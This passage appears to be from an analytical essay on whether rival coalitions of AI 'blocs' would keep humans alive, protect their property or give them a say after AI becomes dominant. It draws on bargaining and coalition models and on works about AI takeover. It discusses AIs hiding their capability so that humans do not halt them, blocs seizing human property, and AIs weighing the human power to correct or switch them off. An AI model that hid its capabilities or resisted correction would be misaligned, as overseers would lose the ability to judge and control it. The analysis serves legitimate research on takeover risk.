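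How much humans add also depends on the number of blocs. If there are three blocs of 33 and two combine, they lead the third by 33, and adding humans raises their chance of winning by less than 0.02 points. Four equal blocs could split two against two, which is the best case for humans. Even then, if guarding human cities ties up more than one unit of strength, the coalition is weaker with humans than without them.

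Blocs would probably find it hard to judge each other's strength. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists reasons why the military strength of AI systems with roughly human-level power would be hard to estimate, and several also apply when one AI judges another. Test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and they might fight over information and networks more than territory. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Other reasons, such as not knowing how weapons made for use against people would affect machines, matter less between AIs.

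A bloc might also mislead its rivals on purpose. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that humans would halt if they knew how capable it was. If hiding has little downside and highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their capability, including those that care about humans. A bloc that expected the others to combine against the strongest would have a similar reason to look weaker than it was.

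Mutual inspection, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to use, would remove some of this doubt. But they describe using it to check whether another AI is honest, and an honest bloc can still be wrong about how it would do in a war nobody has fought. A bloc might also refuse to be completely open. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, points out that parties may be unable to prove their capabilities without giving up a strategic advantage, and that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that secret loyalties inside AI systems could be very hard to detect, especially for inspectors with much weaker technology, though blocs of similar strength would not have that handicap. Blocs should therefore learn more from inspection about each other's intentions than about who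 would win.

The uncertainty that makes humans worth recruiting also makes war more likely. In the bargaining model that Goldstein uses, war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so if they agree on the odds, some peaceful division is always better for both than fighting. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize and each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning. Each then expects 52% of the prize from fighting and will accept no less in a settlement. Those demands add up to 104%, so no settlement can satisfy both. Humans in one of the coalitions might still suffer badly in the war because, as Goldstein notes, data centres may be inside human cities.

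### A reserve against defection

Humans would usually be too weak to replace a bloc that defected. If three AI blocs each have a weight of 33 and humans have 1, a coalition of two blocs has 66. If one of them defects to the third bloc, the other has only 33, or 34 with humans, against 66. If the coalition includes the third bloc instead of humans, it has 99 and would still have 66 after losing any one member.

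The third bloc would want a much larger share than humans would, but unlike humans, it could serve as a reserve partner. A coalition of all three blocs would also be dangerous for humans, because they would be the only outsiders left to take from.

Four blocs of 24.75 give a better result. If three of them form a coalition and one defects to the fourth, the two sides have 49.5 each and humans break the tie. This works only if the two sides are within one unit of each other.

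A different kind of insurance might help humans even though they could not replace a defector. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008), studies groups with no outside authority to enforce promises. Members who together hold more than half of a group's strength can throw out the rest, who lose their power for good. Those who remain divide the gains in proportion to their strength, so each wants partners with as little combined strength as possible. But members also look ahead, and nobody wants to join a coalition that will throw them out next.

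Suppose two blocs have strengths of 5 and 4.9 and humans have 0.2. Together, the blocs could easily exclude humans. But the stronger bloc would then have 5 of the remaining 9.9, which is more than half, and could exclude the weaker one. The weaker bloc foresees this and refuses to help. Humans would not join the weaker bloc against the stronger one either, because they know it would exclude them afterwards. All three therefore stay, since the humans' 0.2 brings the total to 10.1 and leaves neither bloc with a majority.

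The same rules give very different results when the strengths change slightly.

| Strengths of the blocs | Human strength | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4.9 | 0.2 | both blocs and humans |
| 5 and 5 | 0.2 | both blocs |
| 5 and 4.7 | 0.2 | the stronger bloc alone |
| 33.3, 33 and 32.7 | 1 | the two weaker blocs and humans |
| 35, 33 and 31 | 1 | all three blocs |

With two blocs, humans are safe only if the gap between the blocs is smaller than human strength but not zero. If the blocs are exactly equal, neither can throw out the other, so they do not need humans between them. If the gap is larger than human strength, the stronger bloc has a majority by itself. In the first row, the stronger bloc would gain that majority by growing 3% while the others stayed the same size.

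If three blocs were almost equal, the two weaker ones would form a coalition with humans and exclude the strongest. They could exclude it without humans, but they need humans to keep the peace between them afterwards. In the last row, humans are too weak to keep the peace between any two blocs. A coalition of all three blocs is then stable without humans, because any two that excluded the third would turn on each other.

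The argument also fails if the blocs can bind themselves. If the bloc with 5 could prove that it would never turn on the bloc with 4.9, the two could safely exclude humans. Mutual inspection might provide that proof, as might a "treaty bot", Assadi's term for a jointly built AI that enforces the agreement. Assadi doubts that treaty bots would work perfectly, since one party could hide a back door during construction. But they would only have to make excluding humans safe enough to be worth the risk.

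The model also assumes that the stronger bloc always wins, however small its advantage, and that fighting destroys nothing. If the margin between the two blocs has a standard deviation of 0.5, the stronger one would win a fight only about 58% of the time. If fighting also destroyed a fifth of the prize, the stronger bloc could expect about 46% of the original prize from attacking, less than the 50.5% it would receive by sharing with the weaker bloc. The two could then keep the peace without humans. Uncertainty about strength therefore makes humans less useful as a buffer, although it makes them more useful as recruits in some contests.

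### The fear of being next

Blocs may also hold back from harming humans because they fear what would follow. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, the economist Robin Hanson asks why short people do not kill all the tall people tonight. He answers that the survivors would have to worry about which group was next, and that the first attack would make later ones easier to organise. He thinks this is one reason societies do not get rid of their retirees, and that robots could leave humans alone for the same reason.

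Assadi applies the argument to property. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide their roughly $1 trillion of wealth. Assadi thinks the states refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but more because they know that nobody's property would be safe afterwards. On this view, humans could keep their property even after their labour had become worthless.

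Fear of later losing everything could keep AI blocs from seizing humans' property, but by a rough calculation, the added risk would have to exceed the humans' share of all property. Suppose humans own a share h of everything and equal blocs own the rest. If the blocs seize the humans' share and divide it equally, each bloc's holdings rise by the same proportion. If the seizure also adds a probability q that any given bloc will later lose everything, the blocs gain on average only when q is smaller than h. An added risk of just over 4% is therefore enough to protect humans who own 4% of everything, but the risk has to exceed 50% if they own half. Humans own nearly everything now, so this fear would protect them least at the beginning, when they might still have other ways to defend themselves.

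The blocs will also fear less for themselves if they see a clear line between humans and AIs. Americans in one state can imagine being in Alaska's position, but an AI bloc might not see itself in a human's. Assadi recognises that the blocs could instead settle on property rights for AIs alone. But he expects AIs to enter the economy gradually, through organisations that include both humans and AIs, which would make the line harder to draw. Hanson also relies on integration, because violence is more common between groups that live apart.

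Assadi's historical cases give this argument limited support. When Andrew Jackson's government broke treaties with the Cherokees and removed them from their land, other Native nations became less willing to trust American offers, which made later wars more costly. But those nations were potential victims themselves and could still fight. The argument depends on AI blocs fearing for their own property, and the case does not show that white Americans began to fear for their own farms. Soviet Russia's economy did collapse after the government seized industry and crops in 1918–21, but the government was taking from people whose work it needed.

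### What humans could withhold

AI blocs would include humans for legitimacy only if some audience thought humans belonged in the coalition and the blocs wanted that audience's cooperation. The most obvious audience is humans, who could withhold their labour, their recognition of who owns what, and their consent to the coalition's rule.

Labour gives people influence even where they cannot vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and relied on most people to obey without force. It compares a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less reason to listen to its citizens. Forethought makes a similar point about rulers who take power with the help of AI. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order,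 but strikes and civil disobedience would be less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

In Mohseni's model, this leverage could disappear quickly. It comes from what an AI gains from human cooperation and the losses humans could impose on it if bargaining failed. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if these gains and potential losses together exceed the value of the resources humans need.

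Suppose AI makes resources in human hands ten times as productive, so that people need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as before. If an AI could produce 80% as much without humans as with them, their cooperation is worth a fifth of its output, and a deal that gives them a tenth can benefit both sides. If it could produce 95% as much without them, their cooperation is worth only a twentieth, so to secure a tenth they would also need to be able to destroy at least another twentieth of its output. If its output then grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, that damage would be a tenth as large a share of its output.

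Rivalry between blocs would not prevent this. Humans would get more for their help if several blocs competed for it, but no bloc would give more than that help was worth. At 95% independence, humans could get at most 5%. Mohseni concludes that competition determines how much humans get for what they supply but "does not create demand" for it.

Humans may not bargain as one party. If many groups of people offer the same work, they can undercut one another until none gets more than it would without a deal. People who control something the blocs cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, could keep their leverage much longer. The blocs might then include a few chip-makers in their coalition and leave the rest of humanity unprotected.

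Humans' legal title to property could give AI blocs a reason to keep them in a coalition even after the blocs no longer need human labour. A bloc that wants a power station might prefer to buy it from its human owners, because rival blocs would recognise a purchase but might dispute a seizure. This motive depends on the blocs settling their claims under human law. They could instead agree to recognise whatever each bloc controls on a certain date, and a human owner's signature would then no longer strengthen a bloc's claim.

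*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm would allow many small trades with humans and give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Mohseni replies that these rights support trade only while an AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules. Once it no longer needs humans, something else has to enforce the law. That could be another AI, in which case humans depend on how much that AI cares about them, or a constraint built into the first AI.

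The motive to seek human consent would last longest if AI systems also cared about that consent. They might refuse to serve a bloc that ruled without it, for instance because their developers trained them to respect human authority. The bloc's leaders would then need humans for much the same reason Acheson needed partners in Korea, even if humans could no longer strike or rebel. But the leaders could replace these systems or train them differently, and they would have a strong reason to do so if obtaining human consent became burdensome.

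Humans have the most leverage before AI can replace human workers. Mohseni recommends using it then to secure commitments about how AI will treat them later, since any agreement made afterwards will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Goldstein explains that this is difficult because a party that expects to become much stronger cannot easily commit to keeping today's terms, and the weaker party may decide to fight while it still has a chance.

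### Blocs that care about humans

A bloc that shares human values could advocate for humans, but only from inside the winning coalition. Suppose any two of three equal blocs can win, and each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the figure Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use in their example. The chance that the winning pair includes an advocate then depends on how the blocs choose their partners.

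| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| One dominant AI shares human values | 10% |
| The winning pair includes an advocate, if pairs form at random | 19% |
| The winning pair includes an advocate, if the other blocs avoid advocates whenever they can | 2.8% |

These figures assume that the blocs' values are independent. Under that assumption, humans do better with several blocs than with a single bloc only if a bloc that advocates for them can find a partner. In the last row, two uncaring blocs always choose each other, so humans have an advocate in the winning pair only when at least two of the three blocs share human values.

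Whether the others avoid the advocate depends on what it asks of them. Suppose it wants 1% of the prize for humans. If it offers its partner 50% and keeps 49%, the partner loses nothing by agreeing. The less the humans need, the easier it is for the advocate to give it to them from its own share.

Needing few resources will not keep humans in the coalition if no bloc cares about them at all. An AI with a goal that more resources always advance loses something by leaving humans even a tiny amount. If it doesn't care about humans and they have no leverage, it has no reason to accept that loss. An AI whose goal can be fully satisfied might leave humans alone once it has achieved that goal, because they are not in its way.

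How much an AI must care about humans depends on what it could do with the resources it leaves them. In Mohseni's model, an AI puts some weight between 0 and 1 on human welfare and the rest on its own goal. Suppose it has all the bargaining power, does not need humans, and has made resources in human hands ten times as productive. With a capability of 10, it must put a weight of about 0.73 on human welfare to leave people as well off as before AI. With a capability of 100, it needs about 0.96, because each unit it leaves to humans takes more away from its own goal. If human productivity also rises to 100, it again needs about 0.73. These numbers depend on the units the model uses to measure benefits to humans and to the AI's goal, so only the way they change is informative.

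Rivalry can weaken even a bloc that cares enough about humans. Suppose every bloc grows in proportion to the resources it keeps, and one bloc gives 10% of its resources to humans in each round while the others give nothing. After ten rounds it will have only 35% as much as each of its rivals, and it may no longer be strong enough to demand anything. If it gives 1%, it will still have 90% as much after ten rounds, but only 37% after a hundred. Giving less therefore slows the bloc's relative decline but doesn't prevent it.

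Several blocs that each care a little about humans may also wait for one another to give. Each benefits when another bloc helps humans, so in Mohseni's model a bloc gives something only if every bloc that cares more has already given all it has. A coalition could solve this by requiring every member to contribute and penalising those that do not. If caring blocs give up 10% of their resources and inspectors catch half of those that give nothing, the penalty must exceed a fifth of an offender's resources to remove the advantage of not contributing. Blocs that care about humans also have a reason to want a large coalition, since rivals outside it do not have to contribute and can grow faster.

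*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI (2026)* examines a similar problem in evolutionary terms. Behaviour that helps humans reduces an AI system's own reproduction, so mutual benefit alone does not explain why such behaviour would spread. In the study's extended model, humans can influence which systems spread by repairing those that fail or giving more resources to those whose behaviour they favour. Humans can do this only while they control something the AI systems need.

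### Being kept alive and having a say

A coalition of AI blocs could keep humans alive, or even provide for them generously, without giving them any say in its decisions. To be full members, humans would need some influence over what the coalition does.

People may grow richer while losing their influence over the economy and the state, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* describes effective human agency as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. Survivors could have food and housing but permanently lack this agency.

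A weaker partner that depends entirely on another's discretion is also less secure. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States. People looked after these animals while they needed them for work, but most disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People also care for pets without needing their work, but owners decide how many pets there will be and how they live.

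Humans' position in the coalition would depend on why the blocs included them. If the blocs need human support in a close contest, humans can bargain for a say by threatening to leave. If the blocs fear setting a precedent, they may respect human lives and property without consulting humans about new decisions. A bloc that cares about humans could look after them as a guardian does. It might also give them a say if it thought they understood their own interests better than it did, or if they valued having a say for its own sake.

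The blocs would give up more by granting people a say than by providing for them, if that say included the power to correct or switch off an AI. Goldstein points out that agreeing to an off-switch shifts power to humans, which makes compromise unusually difficult. In Mohseni's model, an AI that can fully achieve its goal must care more about humans as their power to correct it becomes more effective. If people value control as much as consumption, the AI must place a weight of about 0.17 on human welfare when the chance of correction is one in ten, and 0.5 when it is one in two. This requirement applies even to an AI with a limited goal, which could otherwise provide for humans while giving up little.

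The blocs might more easily accept giving humans a narrower say. Like a minority in one of Lijphart's power-sharing governments, humans could have a veto over decisions that affect their vital interests, such as the use of farmland or the air they breathe, but no vote on how the blocs divide the resources of other planets. This would constrain the blocs much less than a general veto, but it would protect humans only while at least one sufficiently powerful bloc was willing to defend it.
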